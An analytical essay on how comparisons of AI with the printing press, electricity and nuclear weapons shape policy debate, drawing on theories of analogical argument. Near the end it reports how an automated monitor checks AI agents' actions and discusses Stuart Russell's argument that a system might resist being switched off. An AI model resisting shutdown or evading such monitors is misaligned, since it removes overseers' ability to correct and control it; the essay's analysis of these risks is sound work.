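# When comparing AI to earlier technologies misleads debates about its risks

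## How earlier technologies are used in arguments about AI

People who argue about how governments should handle artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with earlier technologies, such as the printing press, electricity, the internet or nuclear weapons, and draw lessons from what happened with them. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, senators and witnesses made about ten such comparisons.

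Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, first appeared before Congress at the hearing, according to Courthouse News' *Senate grills leader at ChatGPT outfit on risks of AI proliferation*. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, asked in his opening remarks what kind of innovation AI would be. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the session, he said it might be like the printing press, which he credited with spreading knowledge and power widely and leading to greater liberty, or like the atom bomb, a breakthrough with terrible consequences that "continue to haunt us to this day". He added that nobody in the room knew the answer, and that it was partly up to the American people to write it. Altman said in his own opening statement, "We think it can be a printing press moment."

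Comparing AI to the printing press and comparing it to the bomb lead to different laws. If AI resembles the press, and the press did good by putting knowledge in many hands, then governments should help AI spread and distrust anyone who wants to decide who may have it. The book historian Sonja Drimmer disputes that account of the press in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (2025). If AI resembles the bomb, governments should control who builds it, inspect the builders and negotiate with other countries. Altman used both comparisons. Shortly after his line about the printing press, he suggested licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a threshold of capability, and he later cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. He did not contradict himself, since he said only that AI *can* be a printing press moment, but his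 policy plainly did not come from that comparison.

US politicians are still considering both styles of policy. In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, argued for safeguards on AI by pointing to existing rules for nuclear weapons and aircraft (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). The same month, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) described a draft bill that would require laboratories to get a permit from a new federal department to work on "advanced" AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years for the worst offenders.

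Much of the 2023 hearing was an argument about which past case to learn from. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Dick Durbin chose social media, where they thought Congress had waited too long. Altman disagreed ("this is not social media"), though earlier in the hearing he had compared AI-made deception to Photoshopped images, which fooled people until they learned to doubt pictures. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience, wanted an international body for AI safety modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Durbin set aside CERN and the nuclear examples because government had taken part in those projects from the first day. But AI innovation, he said, need not stop at a border, and an American agency would have no power over what came from abroad. On jobs, Altman described history as "one long technological revolution" in which people keep finding better work.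 Marcus answered that past performance guarantees nothing and that he expected this time to be different.

### Source, target and argument

An analogy is a comparison that highlights respects in which two things seem alike. The familiar case it starts from is the source, and the case it draws a conclusion about is the target. In Hawley's question the sources are the press and the bomb, and the target is AI. An argument by analogy goes further than a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives it this form:

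1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target also has that feature, or one like it.

An analogy never guarantees its conclusion, and the support it provides varies enormously. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure from water moving through a system of pipes, because similar equations govern both. The philosopher Thomas Reid made a much weaker argument in 1785. He observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons, and he concluded that they might well have inhabitants too. These similarities were real but had little to do with what makes a planet habitable.

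Hawley only asked which earlier technology was the right comparison, so he was not, strictly speaking, making an argument by analogy. To turn his question into an argument, someone has to say which features AI shares with the printing press, and why those features, rather than something else about early modern Europe, brought greater liberty.

### Explaining, suggesting and proving

Speakers put comparisons to at least three different uses, and the wording often gives no clue which one they intend.

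A comparison can serve as an explanation, as in "An electric circuit is like a plumbing system", the example that Gentner and Smith (2012) give in *Analogical Reasoning*. A student who pictures current as flowing water has a way to think about circuits, and the teacher doesn't have to prove that electricity shares water's other properties. Altman used a comparison this way when he asked the senators to think of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature".

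A comparison can also suggest a hypothesis to test by other means. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain. Tests on animals and then on people showed that he was right, and those tests justified prescribing the drug. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use comparisons in a similar way, asking whether AI is more like the light bulb, the electric dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity while people were installing it, and then the extra growth stopped. The dynamo kept prompting new products and new factory layouts, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The microscope made research itself more efficient. Each comparison implies a different path for the economy, and the economists look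 for evidence that would distinguish these paths in adoption figures, patents and what executives tell investors. They conclude that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope.

The last use is to prove a conclusion. The headline of Jones (2024) in *Fortune* reads, "The AI panic looks a lot like early criticism of electricity," and continues, "We know how that turned out." The reader is expected to believe something about how AI will turn out only because critics once said similar things about electricity, without any separate test.

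A comparison needs a full defence only in this last use, as proof, because the conclusion then has no other support. A comparison used to explain succeeds if the listener understands better, and one used to suggest a hypothesis can be weak because testing will show whether the hypothesis is wrong.

In practice people slide from the first use to the third. Altman went on to tell the senators that GPT-4 is a tool over which people have "a great deal of control". How much control people have over an AI system is a factual question, arguably the central one in the debate, but his remark treated the answer as part of what "tool" means. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that "AI is just a tool" and urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. That policy may be right, but calling AI a tool doesn't show that it is. The psychologist Dedre Gentner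 writes in *Analogy* (2025) that analogies show what two cases have in common and also "invite projection of inferences" from one to the other, so a listener who accepts the comparison is already partway to accepting the predictions that come with it.

Lists of great inventions work similarly. Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders to think of "the printing press, the steam engine, electricity, computing and the Internet". Read literally, this is a statement about the size of AI's impact. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) complained that the popular comparison with steam is oversimplified and too rosy. That seems fair, since most shareholders are glad to have everything on Dimon's list.

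An analogy can also misdirect research when it is used only to suggest a hypothesis. For years, nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the patterns a vibrating fork would make. The patterns in that light were eventually explained by quantum mechanics.

### Fifty-five analogies

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), the widest survey of them. He sorts them into five themes and notes what each comparison brings to policymakers' attention.

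| Theme | What the comparison is about | Some of Maas's examples | What one of them emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box, organism, alien, trick | Black box: limits to explanation, loss of human understanding |
| Operation | How AI works | Agent, evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids" | Agent: response to goals and incentives, harm when many agents interact |
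| Relation | How people relate to AI | Tool, animal, moral patient, "mind children" | Tool: reliability and engineering, with no special duties towards AI |
| Function | How people use AI, or could | Judge, companion, the new electricity, nuclear weapons | New electricity: use across all sectors, effects on industry and inequality |
| Impact | Side effects of AI | Pollutant, usurper of human decisions, industrial revolution | Pollutant: energy use, or a less reliable supply of online information |

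Only a few of the 55 entries are earlier technologies, so the comparisons that dominate speeches and headlines are a small share of those available. Some entries have conflicting implications. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* notes that calling AI a black box suggests that nobody can understand it, while calling it an organism suggests that scientists could study its development and behaviour as they would an animal's. Electricity and nuclear weapons both appear under "function", but comparing AI to electricity directs attention to how the benefits spread through an economy, while comparing it to nuclear weapons directs attention to rivalry between states and the danger of proliferation.

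Maas mainly argues that "there are always multiple analogies possible" for a new technology, and that whoever puts one forward hides the others. In copyright lawsuits against AI image-generation companies, the plaintiffs called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work. Critics of that description instead compared the systems to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting but keeps no copy. The choice of description affects whether the companies look like infringers or may owe nothing. Maas therefore recommends asking which features a comparison highlights, which it hides, and what other comparisons the speaker could have chosen.

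He also writes that a metaphor cannot in some sense be "wrong", only more or less tenuous and more or less suitable for a purpose. For comparisons that explain, this is sensible. It is too lenient for comparisons that predict. Someone who infers from the history of electricity that AI will do little lasting harm has made a claim that events can refute, and the comparison can be a bad reason for the claim even if events are kind. (Maas himself warns that an analogy can allege characteristics the technology does not have.)

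One response to the abundance of possible comparisons is to use several at once. Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with fifty years of computing for its continuity with what came before. This is better than relying on one comparison for everything, but it leaves open which should take priority when they support different conclusions, for instance on whether the state should license developers.

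### General-purpose technologies and diffusion

Economists group AI with earlier inventions in a more disciplined way, as general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the idea in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992). In their account, many sectors of the economy use such a technology, it has the potential to keep improving, and its improvements make research and development in those sectors more productive. Their historical examples were the steam engine and the electric motor, and their contemporary examples were semiconductors and computers. Baily and colleagues reproduce a longer list that begins with the domestication of plants and includes writing, printing, the railway, electricity and the internet.

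Economists at the OECD find that generative AI appears to have all three properties of a general-purpose technology, though the evidence is early. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) likewise treats AI as a likely general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. This gives comparisons with printing, electricity or the internet a reasonable basis. Comparisons with nuclear weapons lack that basis, because *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts these weapons, as a narrow class of military technology, with AI's uses across the economy. But all three properties concern growth, not whether a technology is dangerous or whether people can stay in charge of it. Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology therefore doesn't show that it will be about as manageable as electricity.

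Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions, and it can lag far behind the technology's invention or improvement. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whom the IMF cites, found that steam's gains in Britain came only after 1830, because the industries that first used steam were a small fraction of the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on this lag. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from the adoption and diffusion of those products. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so the large economic and social effects will take decades. Their use of "normal" includes transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet.

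### The risks in dispute and the systems themselves

The arguments concern four broad kinds of risk. Misuse is deliberate harm done with AI, such as cyberattacks or fraud. Accidents are unintended failures, such as false medical advice. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their operators did not choose, and the operators cannot stop them; Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports warnings from chief executives and whistleblowers that self-improving systems could escape human control. Social disruption includes lost jobs, manipulated elections and harm to children. These risks differ greatly in how much they depend on widespread adoption. Mass unemployment requires thousands of firms to adopt AI, so a history of slow adoption is relevant to it, but a cyberattack requires only one capable system and one attacker. Few Americans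 now seem to doubt that some rules are necessary (91 percent favoured safety guardrails in a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites), and the dispute is mostly about which rules to adopt and how soon.

At the 2023 hearing, Altman described ChatGPT to the senators as a "single player experience" in which a user asks for some text, checks it and perhaps asks for another version. Even in 2024 the public knew AI best for straightforward tasks such as researching information, as the Associated Press recalled in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). By December 2026 the leading systems also work as agents. Given a goal, they can choose and carry out many steps towards it, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing what fails. AI companies also use their models to speed up their own research. Gioino reports that in September more than 20 researchers,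 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them, warned that automating this research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a run of ever faster improvement. Comparisons that people first drew for the ChatGPT of 2023 need checking again for systems that keep working without the user present.

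## How to test an argument by analogy

In argumentation theory, the study of how people support and attack claims in ordinary disputes, the two premises of an argument by analogy have names. Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, calls the claim that the source resembles the target the similarity premise, and the claim about the source alone the base premise. In the *Fortune* headline about electricity, the similarity premise is that AI's critics sound like electricity's, and the base premise is that the fears about electricity came to little. Almost any two things are similar in some way, so a bad argument can have two true premises as easily as a good one. Walton therefore attaches three critical questions to the form:

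1. Do the two cases differ in ways that undermine the similarity?
2. Is the conclusion right even for the source?
3. Is there another similar case that supports a different conclusion?

The first question often limits the cases an argument covers without refuting it. Walton's example is the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 argument about abortion. You wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a sick violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Most people think you may disconnect yourself, and Thomson concludes that a woman may likewise end a pregnancy. But the kidnapped person did nothing to bring the situation about. Walton argues that the analogy therefore supports Thomson's conclusion only where the woman had no choice about becoming pregnant, as after a rape.

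People easily skip the second question because they assume they know what happened in the familiar case. Drimmer's objection to the usual story about the printing press is relevant to this question. If the press did not have the effects Senator Hawley credited it with, we can't infer from its history that AI will have them.

Walton words the third question as being about another case that resembles the source, but in his diagram the extra case resembles the target. Either kind can weaken the argument. If a case resembles the source but turned out differently, that suggests the shared features don't produce the outcome. A case that resembles the target but supports a different conclusion about it is a counter-analogy. At the 2023 Senate hearing, social media and Photoshop were used as rival analogies of this kind.

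### Two columns

Walton's questions leave open how to tell which differences matter. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a layout in 1966 that makes this easier to see. She put the source in one column and the target in another, with corresponding facts side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws up such a table for Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have inhabitants. With two rows added, and with labels from an earlier book by the economist John Maynard Keynes, it looks like this:

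| Earth (source) | Mars (target) | Keynes's term |
|---|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun | Positive analogy |
| Turns on an axis | Turns on an axis | Positive analogy |
| Is subject to gravity | Is subject to gravity | Positive analogy |
| Has a moon | Has moons | Positive analogy |
| Has a year of 365 days | Has a year of 687 days | Negative analogy |
| Has liquid water on its surface | Unknown in Reid's day | Neutral analogy |
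| Supports life | May support life | Neutral analogy (the conclusion) |

Hesse called the relations across a row, which are the similarities and differences between the two cases, horizontal. Vertical relations run down a column and connect facts within a single case, as when sunlight feeds plants on Earth in the left-hand column. Hesse required vertical relations to be causal.

Each row can be classified using Keynes's terms. The positive analogy consists of the features that both cases are known to have, and the negative analogy consists of those that only one of them has. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet found in the target or ruled out there. The conclusion of an argument by analogy always starts in the neutral analogy, because if it were already settled, there would be nothing to argue about. AI is so new that many other features are in the neutral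 analogy too, and features move out of it as the systems change.

Reid's argument consists almost entirely of horizontal relations, which are similarities between the planets and the Earth. He listed these similarities and went straight to the conclusion that the planets may also be inhabited.

### Why counting similarities fails

The natural way to use such a table is to count the similarities and differences. The classic statement of this idea is in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (available on Hume Texts Online), where the character Philo says that any departure from similarity weakens the evidence in proportion. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion.

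The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the idea that an analogy can be judged by counting similarities and differences by first stating it as a rule. Suppose the source and target share *n* known features, the source has *r* features the target lacks, and the target has *s* features the source lacks. Then, absent other reasons, the conclusion has a degree of support *p* greater than zero whenever *n* is at least 1. The value of *p* rises as *n* grows and falls as *r* or *s* grows.

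The philosopher Peter Achinstein's example of swans and line segments shows what is wrong with the counting rule. It compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. The two relations have three real similarities. Both are reflexive, since everything matches itself. Both are symmetric, since if the first swan matches the second, the second matches the first. Both are also transitive, since if the first matches the second and the second matches the third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, so under the counting rule these similarities give some support to the absurd idea that line segments of the same length gather in groups. The rule fails here because it counts shared properties that have nothing to do with why swans flock.

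Everyday analogies go wrong in the same way. Walton gives an example from a logic textbook, in which Lucy expects a new Chevrolet to get good mileage because her friend Tom's does. Both cars have padded steering wheels, vinyl upholstery, tinted windows and white paint, but none of these affects mileage. If only one of the cars has a turbocharger, that difference matters more than all four similarities.

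An extra similarity can even weaken an argument. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is bitterly cold, as Antarctica is, while the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer and so less like Antarctica. Someone who counts would conclude that the Antarctic microbes make life on present-day Mars more likely than life on ancient Mars. But cold works against life, so the better-matching case is the worse candidate. (The encyclopedia uses this example against structure-mapping theory, which rates an analogy by how well the relations in the two cases line up.)

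The number of similarities between two things depends on how a speaker divides them. For example, a speaker can list the facts that a planet orbits the sun, receives sunlight and obeys gravity as one point or as three. In the same way, a speaker can make a long list of ways in which AI resembles electricity, or of ways in which it differs.

One obvious fix is to give more weight to the relevant similarities, but this requires a way to choose the weights, and Walton worries that numbers would be arbitrary. He prefers to settle relevance by argument, using HYPO, a computer program for legal reasoning, as a model. One side cites a past case that shares factors with the present one. The other side responds with a past case that had the opposite outcome, or points to a factor that appears in only one of the two cases. The first side then replies. This procedure is sensible, but both sides still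 need some idea of what makes a factor relevant.

### Starting from what happened in the source

In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) judges relevance by the vertical relations. His "articulation model", first developed in a 2010 book, has two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection within the source, often a causal one, between the shared features and the outcome that the speaker projects onto the target. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

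The speaker has to spell out the prior association first, because it identifies the critical features of the source, X₁ to Xₙ, without which the outcome would not have followed. The speaker then looks for their counterparts in the target, X₁* to Xₙ*. The argument passes if at least one counterpart is known to be present, which Bartha calls overlap, and none is known to be absent. A single critical disanalogy, meaning a critical feature that the target is known to lack, defeats the argument.

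A problem from school mathematics illustrates the method. Among rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area. The analogous conjecture is that the cube has the largest volume among boxes whose edges have a fixed total length. Bartha starts from the proof for rectangles. If the sides are *x* and *y*, a fixed perimeter means that *x* + *y* equals a constant *c*, so the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). By calculus, the maximum is at *x* = *c*/2, where the two sides are equal. The critical features are those the proof uses, namely the formulas for perimeter and area, the fixed perimeter and the theorem about maxima. Boxes have matching formulas, and calculus has a matching theorem for functions of two variables. The conjecture therefore passes the test, and it is also true. Boxes differ from rectangles in other ways, such as having corners where three edges meet, but the proof doesn't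 depend on those differences.

The method also works where there is no proof to consult. Walton analyses the closing speech in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, a lawsuit over the plutonium contamination of Karen Silkwood, a technician at a nuclear fuel plant. Her family's lawyer, Gerry Spence, compared the plutonium to an escaped lion. The law makes the lion's owner pay for the harm it does, however good the cage was, unless the injured person let it out. Spence argued that the company likewise had to pay because its plutonium escaped, and the jury held the company liable for more than ten million dollars.

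The legal rule that applies to both a lion and a lump of plutonium depends on only a few features: something dangerous, in the defendant's keeping, got out and hurt a person who had not released it. Counting similarities would be a poor test of the comparison, because the two share almost nothing else. It is irrelevant that plutonium is not an animal, since the rule does not depend on that. If the company had proved that Silkwood took the plutonium out herself, that would have been a critical disanalogy.

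The test applies to critics of a comparison as well as its supporters. People who reject comparisons between AI and electricity often list ways the two differ. Such a list weakens the comparison only if someone shows that electricity's history depended on one of the features that differ.

### Reid's planets, scored twice

Suppose someone in 1785 had scored Reid's argument for life on Mars by counting similarities to Earth. Mars would have scored four, because it orbits the sun, receives its light, turns on an axis and is subject to gravity. The differences would have been its greater distance from the sun, its longer year and its lack of any known moon. Jupiter shares the same four similarities and also had known moons, so it would have scored five and looked like a better home for life than Mars, although it has no solid surface.

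In 1877 the astronomer Asaph Hall discovered that Mars has two moons. Under the counting rule, this would have changed Mars's score from four against three to five against two, making life there more probable, even though nobody had learned anything new about the planet's water, air or warmth.

Reid's version fails the first step of Bartha's test because he did not explain how an orbit, a rotation or a moon helps to produce life on Earth. A defender can repair it by pointing out that all known organisms need liquid water and a source of energy, so these features are critical, though others may be too. In 1785 astronomers knew that Mars received sunlight, so it shared a critical feature with Earth, as the test requires. They did not know whether it had liquid water. Since there was no known critical difference between the planets, the repaired argument made life on Mars a possibility worth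 investigating.

The verdict has since changed for life on the Martian surface today. The surface is too cold, and the air too thin, for liquid water to last, which is a critical disanalogy with Earth. This does not rule out life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when conditions were probably milder. The test shows which version of the claim is weak and what evidence would change that, whereas counting similarities gives a single score for the whole planet.

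Astronomers had only one inhabited planet to study, so they could not tell from astronomy alone which features of the Earth were critical to life and which were accidents. Biologists could, because they had studied many organisms and knew what kept them alive. Comparisons with earlier technologies face the same difficulty. Each technology has one history, in which many things happened at once, so a feature's presence does not show that it mattered. To show that, a historian needs evidence of how the feature worked, or a comparison between countries or industries that had it and others that did not.

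### General schemes and local facts

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that the search for a general test is a mistake because no general scheme can justify an analogy. In his view, only a particular fact that covers both cases can justify one. He calls this the fact of analogy.

Norton's best example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit part, as mountain tops do on Earth at sunrise. Norton says the argument depends mainly on the fact that the dark shapes on the Moon are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, and little on the Moon's similarity to the Earth. Given that fact, geometry shows that the bright points are high ground, and Galileo calculated that the highest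 rose about four miles. The Earth was only a convenient illustration, and a head turning towards a lantern would have done as well, since the light catches the tip of the nose first.

Engineers test analogies by measurement. The "Reynolds analogy" lets them estimate how much heat a hot gas loses to the walls of a tube from how much friction slows the gas, because the friction is easier to measure. It can be written as an equation, *f*/8 = St, where *f* (the friction factor) measures the loss of momentum and St (the Stanton number) measures the rate of heat transfer. Engineers checked the equation by measuring both sides, not by weighing similarities against differences, and found that it fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids but holds roughly for turbulent gases.

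Norton objects that each refinement of Bartha's scheme calls for further rules. To apply the test, people must already know what causes or explains what in the source, and there is no agreed general theory of causation to settle that. At crucial moments, he says, they still rely on intuition. He also scorns textbook warnings against "false analogy", because the examples look false only to readers who already know the answer. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that sound travels through air and water waves through water, so they concluded that light waves needed a medium too, which they called the ether. They knew of no critical disanalogy, so their argument would probably have passed Bartha's test even though its conclusion was wrong.

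In reply, Bartha agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy and says he never meant to offer one. His conditions are fallible guidance for an imagined advocate defending an analogy to a polite but sceptical critic. However, he argues that Norton's account covers too few cases. Galileo could rely on optics he already understood, whereas researchers are often still looking for the fact that unites two cases, and they find it only at the end, if at all. Mathematicians guess that a result about triangles has a counterpart for solids before they have the general theorem. The physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks had no independent evidence that atoms behaved that way. Their idea failed, but it was reasonable to test, and Norton's theory does not explain why it was reasonable.

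Bartha seems right about the early stages of an inquiry, where much of the argument about AI takes place. If researchers already had a well-supported law about how societies absorb powerful technologies, they could apply it to AI directly, without comparing AI to the printing press. But Norton is right that settling the matter requires evidence about the target itself, so an advocate whose analogy passes Bartha's test still has to examine AI directly.

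Philosophers also disagree about whether an analogy adds any support to a conclusion once someone has stated the principle behind it. Liao (2024), in *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments*, describes an "eliminative view", on which similarities only help people notice a principle, and the principle then supports the conclusion by itself. The paper gives the example of an American case in which a passenger lost money from his cabin on a steamboat. The court compared the boat to an inn, where the innkeeper is liable for guests' belongings. On the eliminative view, the real argument was that anyone who offers accommodation for the night owes a duty of care, and the comparison to an inn could be left out. Critics of this view, such as the philosopher Trudy Govier, reply that people often reason from one case to another without committing themselves to any principle. Liao also defends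 analogy as a distinct kind of argument, in which the similarities cannot be removed.

Asking for the principle behind an analogy is good practice whichever side of that dispute is right. "AI is like electricity" is hard to check, but it becomes easier if the speaker states a principle such as "technologies that firms must reorganise themselves to use take decades to change the economy". That can be checked against other technologies, and then against what firms are doing with AI. A speaker who cannot state any such principle probably has no prior association in mind.

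### Worth investigating or probable

Passing Bartha's test shows only that a conclusion is a serious possibility that deserves investigation, not that it is likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the confusion between the two to the word "plausible", which can mean either that a claim has passed a first screening and is worth looking into, or that it has a certain degree of probability. The encyclopedia warns that translating between these senses is difficult, and advises keeping them separate.

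Charles Darwin and Benjamin Franklin both used analogies to support a hypothesis, but looked to other evidence to test it. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with animal and plant breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and he rested his case on how many facts the theory could explain. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve respects in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid, so he suggested that it would probably attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting this attraction with the twelve shared features, only that they occurred together in the laboratory. Partly for this reason, Bartha accepts strong correlations as well as causes as a prior association. Franklin called his conclusion probable and then wrote "Let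 the experiment be made" to propose testing it.

Policy debates often lack the experiment, and speakers move from the weaker claim to the stronger one without it. The *Fortune* headline does this, since a resemblance between two sets of critics is far from enough to make a similar outcome likely. The same mistake can occur in comparisons meant as warnings. Someone who points out that AI and nuclear weapons could both cause mass deaths may have shown that catastrophe deserves study, but not how likely it is.

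Showing that a conclusion is probable, rather than just possible, takes more evidence. According to Norton's summary of Bartha's model, an argument that passes the first test is stronger when the prior association is stronger, when the positive analogy is more extensive, and when several analogies support the same conclusion. Archaeologists often have to interpret ancient objects by comparing them with those of living peoples, and they combine moderately strong analogies with other kinds of evidence.

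How much a speaker has to show depends on the policy they support. A serious possibility of grave harm can be enough to justify research, monitoring or a precaution with few drawbacks, but not a ban with serious drawbacks. A speaker who wants governments to hold back because AI will turn out as harmless as some earlier technology also has to give evidence of how likely that is.

Anyone who offers an earlier technology as a guide to AI should be able to answer these questions:

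1. Did the source turn out the way the speaker claims?
2. What connected the features it shares with AI to that outcome, and what is the evidence for the connection?
3. Which features of the source were critical, and is AI known to lack any of them?
4. Is there a counter-analogy with an equally good prior association that supports a different conclusion?
5. Does the comparison make its conclusion probable or only worth investigating, and which of the two does the proposed policy need?

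## Agency, speed and self-improvement: what is said to set AI apart

Critics of historical comparisons usually say that AI differs from earlier technologies because it acts on its own, improves unusually fast, or helps to build its own successors. Each claim has a weak version that is also true of many older machines and a strong version that is true of few or none. Even a real difference may not undermine a comparison. For example, AI's agency undermines the comparison with electricity only if people kept control of electricity partly because generators and motors never chose what to do. Settling whether agency matters in this way requires a definition of it that can be checked against cases.

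### Agency

Agency is the capacity to pursue an objective over many steps, choosing the steps without a human decision at each one. This definition doesn't require consciousness or desire. It covers both how wide a range of steps is open to the system and how far the system can go between human decisions, which don't always go together.

| Case | Source of the objective | Steps open to it | Human decisions along the way |
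|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Whoever sets the dial | Heating on or off | None, for months at a time |
| Trading algorithm | The firm that runs it | Buy, sell, cancel or wait, at various prices | None for single trades, though staff set limits and can halt it |
| Corporation | Owners, directors and the law | Almost anything people can do | At nearly every step, by someone inside it |
| Coding agent | The user's request | Anything that code can do on the computers it can reach | At the start and the end, with some approvals in between |

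The thermostat would rank above the coding agent if independence from people were the only criterion, but its designer decided in advance which of two steps follows each temperature reading, so it has almost nothing to choose. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that one can credit a thermostat with simple beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. Doing so is harmless, but it doesn't help anyone predict more than they could from the wiring diagram.

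A trading algorithm can do little except place orders, but it places them much faster than anyone can follow. In August 2012 faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to US stock markets in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $400 million. The loss came from the software's speed and the lack of a human decision at each trade, so even a system with narrow agency can do serious damage.

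Corporations are the hardest case for the claim that agency sets AI apart. They pursue aims for decades, outlive their founders and do things that no single member chose. People have lived with corporations for centuries, but that doesn't prove a society can manage powerful agents that aren't human. People make the decisions inside a corporation, and much of the law's control over it works through them. An accountant can refuse to sign false accounts, a worker can go to the regulator, and a prosecutor can charge a director. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI agents could keep the same objective but lose many of these checks.

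A coding agent can take a wide range of steps and work independently for long stretches. A user who asks it to fix a bug doesn't choose any of the steps it takes. At Anthropic, people can no longer review every step its agents take. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), summarised the company's figures on more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026. An automated monitor checks actions before the agents carry them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly the 50 most urgent are sent to a person.

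### Actor or machine

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that policymakers have fallen into an "analogy trap" by classing AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. They think some AI systems now hold power themselves, as a fourth kind of actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. Earlier technologies, they write, mainly amplified existing actors: the printing press amplified speech, electricity powered industry and the internet connected people around the world.

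They count something as an actor when others arrange their behaviour around its operations, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. They don't claim that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. Their precedent is the corporation, which courts came to treat as an actor because people were already bargaining with it, regulating it and holding it to account, not because anyone thought it had a soul. They see AI being treated the same way when a bank freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it, or when a hiring manager considers only the applicants that screening software let through. A market doesn't meet their test, however strongly it shapes behaviour, because no identifiable decision-maker sets its prices.

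This test measures influence, not agency. A traffic light arguably passes it, since drivers plan around it, treat red as a command and can't easily override it. A fraud-detection system can have great influence with little agency, because it repeats one kind of decision much as a thermostat does, while a coding agent working on a hobby project has considerable agency but hardly any influence. The contrast with earlier technologies is also less sharp than the paper suggests, since lenders were using statistical methods for credit scoring, one of its own examples, decades before modern AI. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make a good case for letting people challenge automated decisions, but their test is little help in judging whether operators could stop a system that pursued the wrong aim.

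The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen takes nearly the opposite view. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay calling for much faster development of AI. According to Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, he dismissed several of the arguments for guardrails as an "irrational" moral panic. Andreessen wrote in the essay that AI "doesn't have goals" and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Animals have drives because evolution shaped them to fight for survival, he argued, whereas people build, own and control AI. (Some social scientists also resist talk of AI as an actor and class it with print as a cultural technology.)

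The word "goal" can mean something a creature wants, or a result that a system keeps steering towards when conditions change. Andreessen may well be right that AI wants nothing. A chess program doesn't want to win either, but if its opponent blocks one attack it finds another, and the best way to predict its moves is to assume that it is trying to win. Coding agents have goals in the second sense, and people can lose control of a system that has goals only in that sense.

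Andreessen's point about evolution counts against one familiar fear, because there is no reason to assume that an AI system has an animal's drive to survive or dominate. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a different reason why a system might resist being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone turns it off first, so staying on is useful for almost any task. Even without a survival instinct, a system could resist if it planned well enough to take this into account and had no stronger objective of leaving the off switch alone.

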